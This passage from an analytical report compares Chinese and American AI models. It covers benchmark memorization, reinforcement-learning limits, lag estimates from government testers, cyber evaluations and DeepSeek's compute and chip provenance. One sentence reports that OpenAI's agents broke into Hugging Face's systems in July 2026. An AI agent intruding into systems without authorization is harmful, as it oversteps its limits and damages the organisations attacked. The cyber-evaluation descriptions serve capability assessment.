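Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 questions, which it could hardly have solved without seeing the whole question. On LiveMathBench, which was released after the model, the figure was 2%. This is strong evidence that Qwen's pre-training data included MATH-500 questions, often with solutions. The MATH-500 gains that university replications reported for Qwen models are therefore less reliable than they seemed.

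Memorized answers could also make a base model look more capable at large k. They probably don't explain the nine-point lead that Yue and colleagues found on Minerva, where the smaller Qwen models show almost no sign of memorization.

To test rewards on questions that no model could have seen, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps. The answers are often long decimals, so an all-or-nothing reward would almost never be positive. They used a graded one instead:

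$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

Here a is the model's answer, b is the true answer, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains that mostly vanished on the 10-step problems. Rewarding wrong answers and penalizing right ones made performance collapse.

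Wu and colleagues conclude that memorization is the main reason random rewards work on Qwen. Their experiment shows that such rewards don't improve calculation in general, but the long arithmetic problems they used differ from MATH-500 in more than how familiar they are to the model. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar questions, which recalling answers alone can't explain. The model's habit of writing code probably also contributes.

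*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memorization account by locating the effect in particular layers of the network. But it treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward. That partly assumes the conclusion, since a model could also improve on a question it had never seen.

### Objections to pass@k

A model can get the right answer by luck, especially with many attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 attempts, the most that Yue and colleagues used. To address this, they discarded questions that a model could sometimes answer without reasoning and read the chains of thought for the hardest ones left. The base model had at least one sound chain for five of the six questions they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. Base models also caught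 up with trained ones on programming problems, where a guess can't pass the tests, so luck doesn't explain the pattern.

It is less clear how well pass@k measures ability. In the two-problem example, the trained model still solves B once in a thousand attempts, so it would catch up again at a large enough k. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would eventually contain a solution, but argue that 128 or 1,024 attempts are within practical reach. This is reasonable for programming with automatic tests. But a user who can't check the answers gains nothing from one right answer among a thousand, so for that user a rise in the success rate from 1% to 90% is, in practice, a new ability.

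Pass@k also treats attempts as independent, so it can't measure how well a model learns from a failed one. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *REVES*, prove that two models can be equally accurate on first attempts but differ in how well they correct a wrong answer after feedback. They trained models specifically to revise and check near misses. On LiveCodeBench, with test results as feedback, these models scored 6.5 points higher than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

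### When training goes beyond the base model

Nvidia researchers made the most direct reply to Yue and colleagues. In their ProRL project, they trained a model for thousands of steps and reported that it could then solve problems its starting model had failed on. *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* acknowledges that ProRL's gains later shrank and performance sometimes declined. Nvidia's next method, BroRL, increases the number of attempts per question during training, a change that had also helped in the Tsinghua experiments. Longer training alone is probably not enough, since the model in Yue and colleagues' GRPO run solved fewer problems as training went on, when tested with 256 attempts per problem.

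Nobody outside the developer knows what was in an ordinary model's pre-training data, so it is hard to tell whether a solution is new. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem by training 100-million-parameter models from scratch at Carnegie Mellon University, using only generated word problems, such as counting the animals in a zoo. (Xiang Yue didn't work on the Tsinghua study.) The number of arithmetic operations set the difficulty. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

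Pre-training covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The team then applied GRPO to problems of different difficulty and measured pass@128.

- On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but never pass@128, whatever the difficulty of the training problems.
- On problems with 11 to 20 operations, training on those with 11 to 14 improved pass@128, by up to 42% in the best case. The base model could solve some problems with 11 to 14 operations but almost none with 15 or more.
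- Training on problems far beyond the base model's range, or only on ones it already handled well, brought no comparable gain.

Zhang and colleagues say this reconciles the two sides. Yue and colleagues used ordinary mathematics and programming, which pre-training covers heavily, while studies that found new abilities mostly used unfamiliar synthetic tasks. The explanation fits the evidence well, as well as Z.ai's and DeepSeek's choice of training tasks that were hard but not out of reach. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training on an ordered sequence of tasks, or curriculum, can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model.

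The models in the Carnegie Mellon study are tiny, however, and the new ability is combining familiar operations into longer chains. The study doesn't show that reinforcement learning can produce a kind of reasoning that the base model lacks altogether.

### What this means for pre-training

Even in experiments that favor reinforcement learning, its success depends on the base model. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a skill learned in one setting, such as problems about zoos, would transfer to another, such as problems about schools. Reinforcement learning failed to transfer the skill when the new setting made up 0.1% or less of the pre-training data, but at 1% it succeeded even on the hardest problems. Pre-training had to include some simple examples from the new setting, but it didn't have to teach the full skill there.

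If this holds for large models, a laboratory can't replace pre-training with reinforcement learning indefinitely. Reinforcement learning would make occasional successes reliable and somewhat extend the range of problems the model can solve, but the gains would then shrink until the laboratory had a better base model. Progress in reasoning would still depend on pre-training, and so on the computation available for it. The R1 paper had suggested much the same.

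A base model can also be improved without making it larger. Zhang and colleagues added a stage between pre-training and reinforcement learning, called mid-training, in which the model continued to predict text but on problems near the limit of its ability. With the same total computation, adding this stage beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Alibaba used a similar stage to train Qwen3. Distillation from a stronger model can also raise the limit of a model's ability.

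None of these experiments shows where the limit is for the largest models. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for 450 steps in their longest run, while DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400. Comparing the pass@k of R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3-Base would be a more direct test. DeepSeek has published the weights of both, so any group with enough chips could do this.

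## The gap to American models and the pace of progress

Most of the scores that Chinese laboratories publish come from their own tests. Government institutes and independent groups have run the same models on other tasks, some of which were kept private so that developers couldn't train on them. In 2026 these testers mostly found the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. The gap was small in competition mathematics and large in long tasks that involved using tools.

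### American government tests

In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared R1, R1's May 2025 update and DeepSeek-V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model won on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks. CAISI is not a neutral party, since the announcement quotes the commerce secretary saying that "American AI dominates" and his department also administers the chip export controls.

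It does publish scores for each benchmark, which lets readers check its summaries. That December, CAISI added Kimi K2 Thinking:

| Benchmark (% solved) | R1 | V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 72.6 | 79.3 | 83.8 | 86.9 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 75.0 | 86.2 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software bugs) | 25.4 | 54.8 | 56.2 | 63.0 |
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 26.7 | 36.7 | 50.5 | 65.6 |
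| Cybench (cyber) | 16.7 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 73.5 |

CAISI called Kimi only a modest improvement on V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. CAISI's own scores are more favorable than that description, with Kimi gaining 14 points on one of the two cyber tests and scoring above GPT-5 in mathematics. On Cybench, the other cyber test, Kimi did not improve on V3.1 and scored 33 points below a model released three months earlier.

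DeepSeek's V4-Pro followed in April 2026. It was about two months behind the best American models according to DeepSeek's own results, but CAISI estimated that it was about eight months behind, level with GPT-5. On public tests, V4-Pro came fairly close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison. For example, it scored 90% on the hardest GPQA questions, against 96% for GPT-5.5. The gap was much wider on PortBench, a private test of rewriting command-line tools in another programming language, where V4-Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks before it had the results, so it didn't select them for DeepSeek's poor scores.

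Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, fits the same pattern. Z.ai placed its coding ability between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that it scored 75.3% on the public SWE-Bench Verified but 41.7% on PortBench, where it was significantly below the older Opus 4.6. Across all its benchmarks, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which was then six months old.

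The cost comparison shifted in DeepSeek's favor. In 2025, CAISI found that one American model matched DeepSeek's best model at 35% lower cost on average. In 2026, DeepSeek's V4-Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the nearest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks.

### How testers turn scores into months

The simplest method looks up when the leading closed model first reached the score that the open model has now. If an open model with score S comes out on date D, and a closed model first scored at least S on date T, then

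$$\text{lag} = D - T$$

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applies this to an index of many benchmarks run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2 scored 51, which GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model scored 60, so a lag of 3.4 months can coexist with a nine-point deficit if the frontier has just jumped.

CAISI combines its benchmarks with item response theory, a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and fits them all at once so that the chance of model i solving task j is

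$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

CAISI then rescales ability so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points and V4-Pro has 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times V4-Pro's. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI weights five domains equally, and V4-Pro was nearly level in two of them, mathematics and science, so a test set with more mathematics would have given a shorter lag.

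The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the leading models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, as measured by its own combined score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and refitted the index, and it counted an open model as having caught up if that model came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples.

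That rule is generous, because a model that is probably worse can still count as level. When Epoch required the open model's score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. Under this stricter rule, Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026, had still not matched the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored five months earlier. Epoch also reports an average gap of 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so the same data can support a lag of four, six or eight months.

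In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated a lag of three months and 7 points, which it compared to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In the May 2026 scores, those two models are less than 3 points apart. The scale evidently shifted between editions, so the change from 7 points to 8 means little.

Epoch compares open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. The distinction made little difference in May 2026, because the leading open models were Chinese and Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored slightly below Kimi K2.6.

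### Cyber tasks, short and long

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, has the clearest comparison of short and long tasks. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. It also ran them ten times on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

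With these results, there are five estimates of GLM-5.2's lag, ranging from 3.4 months to nearly 7:

| Measure | Comparable American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Cyber benchmarks (CAISI) | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| All benchmarks (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Long network attack (AISI) | Opus 4.5 | nearly 7 months |

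AISI's main estimate was a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Even 7 months understates V4-Pro's lag, because it did worse on the long attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the best models at cyber tasks when it was released.

A small difference in reliability at each step could produce a large difference in success on long tasks. If a single mistake ends the attempt, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes a 32-step task in 52% of attempts, while a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it in 19%. Real agents can recover from mistakes, so this exaggerates the effect. AISI treats its long-task result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, and it can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks cyber skill or the ability to keep a long plan going.

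Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out that same month. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two strongest American models managed six and seven. The institutes also tested it on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, where it scored 32% and never gained full control of the program. The leading American models averaged about 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The institutes had switched off the American models' external safeguards, so ordinary users couldn't get the same results from them.

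K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 but still far behind the frontier models, because they had improved too. AISI had warned that its estimate of a 4 to 7 month gap might not hold after the jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. By October, the best open model, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

### Private tests and hidden dates

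*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares two sets of benchmarks and finds that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch attributes this to open-weight developers tuning their models harder for public tests. Poor hosting could also explain it, since testers often run open models through outside companies that may serve them badly. But hosting can't explain CAISI's results, because CAISI ran the models on its own servers and first reproduced the developers' GPQA scores.

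Kimi K3's result on AA-Briefcase is at least one good counterexample. In this fully private test, models produce spreadsheets, presentations and similar work from thousands of input files. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (July 2026) reported a rating of 1,543 for K3, second only to Claude Fable 5 at 1,574. That gap means Fable would win about 54% of comparisons between the two. K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8, but the result shows that a Chinese model can do well on an agent test that its developer has never seen.

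Release dates are another source of error. Epoch lists o3 as announced in December 2024 and released in April 2025, so a lag counted from its release leaves out four months in which OpenAI already had a version of it. Laboratories also keep some of their best models private. Ideally, the comparison would use the dates when training finished, but developers seldom publish them. Since closed laboratories have more reasons to hold back a finished model, lags based on release dates probably understate the real lags.

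### Index scores at the end of 2026

Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index on 27 October 2026 and now takes 60% of it from tests with private questions or withheld answers (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the old version (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*) and 46 on the new one.

| Date | Best open or Chinese model | Best American model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
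| April 2026 | 54 (Kimi K2.6) | 60 (GPT-5.5) | 6 |
| October 2026, new index | 46 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 12 |
| November 2026, new index | 47 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 65 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 18 |

The April scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). The gap between open and closed models was 3 points just before the index was rebuilt, then jumped to 12 without any change in the models. Leaked test questions may account for part of the jump, but the rebuild also added harder coding and science tasks that models carry out as agents, and the published totals don't separate the two effects. The further rise to 18 in November happened on the new index, so it is real progress by Anthropic.

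Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which gives the November scores, forecasts that the lag could grow to nine months if Chinese laboratories lose access to chips and to American models' outputs. The article also presents Epoch's 6 to 7 months as a general gap in intelligence, but Epoch measured cyber ability.

Other measures from the same autumn give a different impression. According to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at a record low of 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year. He compared scores on one benchmark, LiveBench, where DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. By the same scores, DeepSeek's model made about 14% more mistakes. Neither percentage can be converted into months without knowing how fast the leading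 score was rising.

The gap was also small in mid-November on Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous answers. ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,526 points and Kimi K3, the best Chinese model, 20th with 1,487. Users would therefore prefer Gemini's answer to Kimi's about 56% of the time. But these votes are a poor guide to ability on hard problems. For example, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 ranks well below the older Opus 4.6.

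### How quickly others catch up

About four months passed between OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 and R1 in January 2025. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses WeirdML, a test of writing code for unusual machine-learning problems. It finds that open models had needed more than a year to match GPT-4, and that R1 did not fully catch up on the test. OpenAI had announced o3 a month before R1 came out. Four months was therefore enough time to build the same kind of model but not to catch up with the leader. Chinese developers may also have saved time by learning from American models' outputs.

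Catching up can also be measured in compute, by asking how much less training an ability needs as time passes. Epoch's table lists both a score and an estimate of training compute for many models, which allows a rough calculation:

| Earlier model | Later model with a similar score | Time between them | Fall in compute | Implied fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 version (121.8) | Mixtral 8x22B (121.2) | 10 months | 9 times | 14 times |
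| GPT-4, June 2023 version (121.8) | Gemma 2 9B (119.5) | 12 months | 49 times | 43 times |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) | R1, May 2025 version (142.2) | 3 months | 8 times | about 4,000 times |

The last rate is implausible because it implies that AI training became 4,000 times more efficient in a year. DeepSeek used much less compute than Anthropic at about the same time, and annualizing that difference over a three-month gap produces an enormous rate. Even the first two rows, which start from the same model, differ by a factor of three because they use different successors. Some of Epoch's compute figures are speculative, and the figures leave out failed experiments and the compute used for any stronger model that supplied training data.

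Comparing models from one developer avoids some of these problems. Epoch gives DeepSeek-V3 a score of 133.1, the May 2025 version of R1 142.2 and V3.2 146.5. Estimated training compute rose by only about 27% over those eleven months, so almost all of the 13-point gain came from something other than a larger training run. Reinforcement learning on reasoning is the obvious candidate, since the biggest step is from V3 to R1, though better data and longer answers must have contributed. For comparison, the gap between open and closed models in early 2026 was 8 points.

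### Whether Chinese work moved the frontier

Chinese laboratories that catch up quickly would make the best models better only if American laboratories used their methods or worked faster because of the competition.

American companies use Chinese models. Nvidia offers Kimi to developers on its platform, as its page *moonshotai / kimi-k2-thinking* shows. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. There is also some evidence that American companies use the methods. Nvidia's ProRL, a published research project, applied GRPO, with several of DAPO's changes, to a small model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose how they train their best systems, so nobody outside can say whether GRPO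 or sparse attention made any difference to them.

American laboratories have moved a lot of compute into the kind of training that R1 made famous. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 5% of their compute for post-training in early 2024 and expects the share to reach 55% by late 2026. The shift would probably have happened without DeepSeek, because OpenAI had already shown with o1 that such training worked.

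The evidence that R1 led OpenAI to release models earlier is suggestive at best. A week after R1 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would bring some releases forward. OpenAI released o3-mini four days later, but the company had said in December that the model would arrive around the end of January. There is no way to tell which later releases came early, or by how much, without seeing the company's internal plans.

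Competition could also affect the pace through politics. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for American companies to slow down, but by no more than their lead over China. On that view, an eight-month lead would allow twice as much of a slowdown as a four-month lead, so the choice of benchmark matters for policy. Qian doubts that any measured lead would be enough. She writes that tests showed Chinese models months behind throughout the year, while people in Washington continued to describe China as catching up.

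Benchmark curves can't show why the gap between Chinese and American models narrows, or whether DeepSeek's publications sped up American progress. A Chinese model's score rises in the same way whether its developer found a better method, read about one, trained on a rival's outputs or rented more chips. The gap can also close because the leader has paused. Measuring DeepSeek's effect on American models would require knowing how fast they would have improved if it had published nothing. Scores rose after R1, but R1 appeared four months after o1-preview, while American companies were rapidly adding computing power. R1, o1-preview and the added computing power would all raise scores at nearly the same time.

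## Training costs, chips and the compute left out of the figures

To tell whether a model improved through better methods or more computation, outsiders need to know how much computation its developer used. DeepSeek has published the chip-hours for its final V3 and R1 training runs, and those figures are credible. It has said much less about its other computing, and the evidence conflicts about which chips it used to train V4.

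### The V3 and R1 accounts

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours, then trained R1 on the same chips for about 80 hours. *DeepSeek-R1* converts the chip-hours to dollars at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) uses the same price for V3, which trained on 2,048 H800s.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
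| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

The reasoning stage therefore took about 5% as much computation as training the base model. A company without a base model would have to pay for both, which would cost about $5.9 million at this price.

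The figure of 5,000 GPU hours for V3's post-training looks low partly because DeepSeek distilled V3's reasoning ability from an early model in the R1 series. The figure presumably leaves out the training of that model, since R1-Zero alone took twenty times as many GPU hours.

### Whether the figures are plausible

A rough calculation supports the V3 figure, which some commentators doubted. At about 6 operations per active parameter per token, training V3's 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens requires about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Spread over 2.664 million chip-hours, that is about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip. This is about a third of an H800's peak speed with 16-bit numbers and less than a fifth with the 8-bit numbers that DeepSeek used for much of the work, and neither rate is unusual.

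*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general scaling formulas and gets a similar result, about 2.5 million chip-hours. Its cost estimate of $2.9 million is about half of DeepSeek's, mainly because it assumes a lower price for computation.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that Meta's earlier Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU hours to train on the faster H100 and performed no better than V3. Llama took 11 times as many hours as V3 and uses 11 times as many parameters for every token, all 405 billion of them. The two models trained on similar amounts of text, so most of the difference in hours comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design.

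R1-Zero's figure is also plausible. Its 101,000 chip-hours work out to 68 seconds on one chip for each of its 5.3 million attempts. If attempts averaged 10,000 tokens, generating and training on each one would take less than a tenth of the operations a chip can perform in 68 seconds.

### What the figures leave out

The V3 report says its total excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The R1 paper mentions preparatory experiments on A100 chips with a 30-billion-parameter model, but not how many hours they took. Its cost table also has no line for the failed work on tree search and process reward models, the six distilled models, or the long reinforcement learning run on Qwen2.5-32B.

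Such experiments can be expensive. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open 32-billion-parameter model, describes testing four learning rates for supervised fine-tuning, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. Choosing that one setting took about 37,000 chip-hours, or $74,000 at $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek's entire final R1 stage took 41,000 chip-hours. The Olmo team adds that reinforcement learning needs several experiments for each new base model because there is little theory to predict the best settings.

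The published costs leave out salaries and the cost of collecting data, including the work of the people who rewrote and checked R1's training examples. They are also calculated as if DeepSeek had rented the hardware by the hour, whereas an owner pays for chips, buildings and staff even when the chips are idle. The 2,048 chips that trained V3 provide about 17.9 million chip-hours a year, and the final V3 and R1 runs together used about 16% of that. DeepSeek has not said how it used the rest.

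In *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert calls the price of a final training run "a very unhelpful way to estimate actual cost", but considers it useful for judging how efficiently a developer trains. For example, R1's $294,000 can reasonably be compared with the $534,700 that MiniMax reported for M1's reinforcement learning, since both assume about the same rental price for chips. Neither figure estimates what a company would have to spend to compete with DeepSeek.

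### What a long answer costs to serve

The training figures also leave out the cost of answering users' questions, which rises sharply when a model reasons at length. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so for an answer of T tokens

$$\text{operations} \approx 2 \times 37\ \text{billion} \times T$$

An ordinary answer of 500 tokens needs about 37 trillion operations, and a reasoning model's answer of 10,000 tokens needs about 740 trillion, or 20 times as many. An H800 running at its 16-bit peak could perform those 740 trillion operations in about 0.74 seconds.

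This simple formula leaves out attention and the time spent reading from memory. For each new token, the chip has to read R1's whole cache again, at 70 kilobytes per earlier token. With a short prompt, the totals are roughly:

| | 500 tokens | 10,000 tokens | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations, without attention | 37 trillion | 740 trillion | 20 times |
| Operations for attention | 2 trillion | 850 trillion | 400 times |
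| Cache data read from memory | 9 GB | 3,500 GB | 400 times |

With attention included, the long answer needs about 41 times as many operations as the short one. An H800 would take about a second to read the long answer's cache, longer than the 0.74 seconds for the operations in the first row.

The chip also has to read the model's parameters from memory. At one byte per parameter, the 37 billion active parameters take about 11 milliseconds to read, while the arithmetic for one token takes less than 0.1 milliseconds. A chip serving a single user would therefore spend nearly all its time reading parameters, and a 10,000-token answer would take almost two minutes. Companies avoid this by generating tokens for many users at once, so each reading serves all of them. A mixture-of-experts model needs an especially large group of users because their tokens go to different experts. But each user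 needs a separate cache for their own text, and long chains of thought fill the memory, which limits how many users a chip can serve together.

DeepSeek's own figures give a better idea of the real cost. In March 2025 it published data from one day of serving V3 and R1 on an average of 1,814 H800s. The models processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. At $2 per chip-hour, the day's computing cost $87,072.

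While generating text, each server of eight chips produced about 14,800 tokens per second, or 1,850 per chip. A 10,000-token answer therefore takes about 5.4 seconds of one chip's time, about seven times the 0.74 seconds from the simple formula. It costs 0.3 cents, excluding prompt processing. At the same speed, a 500-token answer would cost about 0.015 cents, and probably less in practice because its cache stays small.

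DeepSeek also calculated a theoretical profit margin of 545%, assuming that every user paid R1's full price. It acknowledged that its real income was much lower, because V3 cost less than R1, many people used the service for free, and it offered discounts at night.

At this rate, three and a half days of serving users costs more than R1's whole reasoning stage, and 64 days costs as much as V3's final training run. For a popular reasoning model, the published training cost soon becomes a small part of the total cost.

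### How many chips DeepSeek has

DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, began buying chips for automated trading years before DeepSeek existed. According to a Financial Times report cited by CSIS, High-Flyer had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022 and had spent about $180 million on two data centers.

SemiAnalysis published the best-known estimate of the total in early 2025. Citing anonymous industry sources, it put the stock that High-Flyer and DeepSeek shared at about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips: 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s. It also counted 10,000 A100s, from an older generation, and estimated that the two companies had spent $1.63 billion on servers.

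SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek has 50,000 Hopper chips, but DeepSeek's own publications account for far fewer. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, and serving used at most about 2,200 on the day in 2025 for which DeepSeek reported figures, quite possibly including the same chips. The rest of the estimate depends on SemiAnalysis's unnamed sources. The total also overstates training capacity, because it includes H20s, which have only about a seventh of an H100's computing power. Measured by computing power, the 50,000 chips are equivalent to about 24,000 H100s.

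The H100s matter most because they were never legal to sell in China, so DeepSeek would have had a reason to hide using them. CSIS considers it likely that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, because much of the model's engineering deals with slow connections between chips, the H800's main weakness. That evidence has little bearing on the other chips DeepSeek owned, and some Chinese media reported that DeepSeek had trained R1 on H100s.

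### Conflicting accounts of V4's hardware

In February 2026, two months before V4 came out, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced, which the United States does not allow to be sold to China. According to The Straits Times' *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, the official said the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data center in China's Inner Mongolia region. The official did not explain how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips.

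The official also predicted that DeepSeek would claim to have used Huawei's chips and might remove traces of American ones, according to another Reuters report in Business Day. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters. Telegraph India's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the ministry was not aware of the circumstances.

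When DeepSeek's V4 came out in April, Huawei said its chips were used for some of the training but did not specify which part, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*. DeepSeek has acknowledged using Nvidia chips but has not said whether they included banned ones.

The New York Times then cited two people in the semiconductor industry who said DeepSeek had still relied on Nvidia chips for training. Its article, republished in The Business Times as *Chinese AI firms push beyond Nvidia as DeepSeek turns to Huawei*, describes Huawei's role as running the finished model. It adds that Chinese companies can use Nvidia chips in foreign data centers over the internet, so access to Blackwell chips would not require a cluster in China.

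These accounts may be compatible. Pre-training takes most of the computation, and Huawei's chips could have handled part of a later stage while Nvidia's did the rest of the training. But no one has published evidence of what Huawei's chips did.

A later experiment shows that such a division of work is possible. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) reports that the Shenzhen government announced in June that 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips had post-trained the model. The Huawei-led team adjusted all of the model's parameters, but it did so after DeepSeek had released the model, so the work doesn't show how DeepSeek trained V4. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) notes that Chinese chips had succeeded at running models but still struggled with training.

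Public disclosures add little. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined documents for the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform in May 2026. Among well-known laboratories, only Z.ai had disclosed training on Huawei's Ascend chips.

### Traces of Blackwell in the published weights

In November 2026, the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue published the first technical evidence in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. His method uses the random values given to a model's parameters before training. Some of these values survive training, such as those for tokens that never occur in the training data.

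The software that generates the numbers starts from a number called a seed and divides the work among the chip's processing units. Kasanmascheff explains in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* that with 48 units, the first one fills positions 1, 49, 97 and so on, while with 40 it fills positions 1, 41, 81 and so on. The arrangement of the surviving numbers therefore depends on the chip's number of units. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout for ones that reproduced the surviving numbers.

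He found the same seed in V3 and V4-Flash. When he ran the software on real chips, an H100 reproduced V3's surviving values, and a Blackwell B300 exactly reproduced 445 of the 469 rows he had selected from V4-Flash. Neither chip reproduced the other model's values. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

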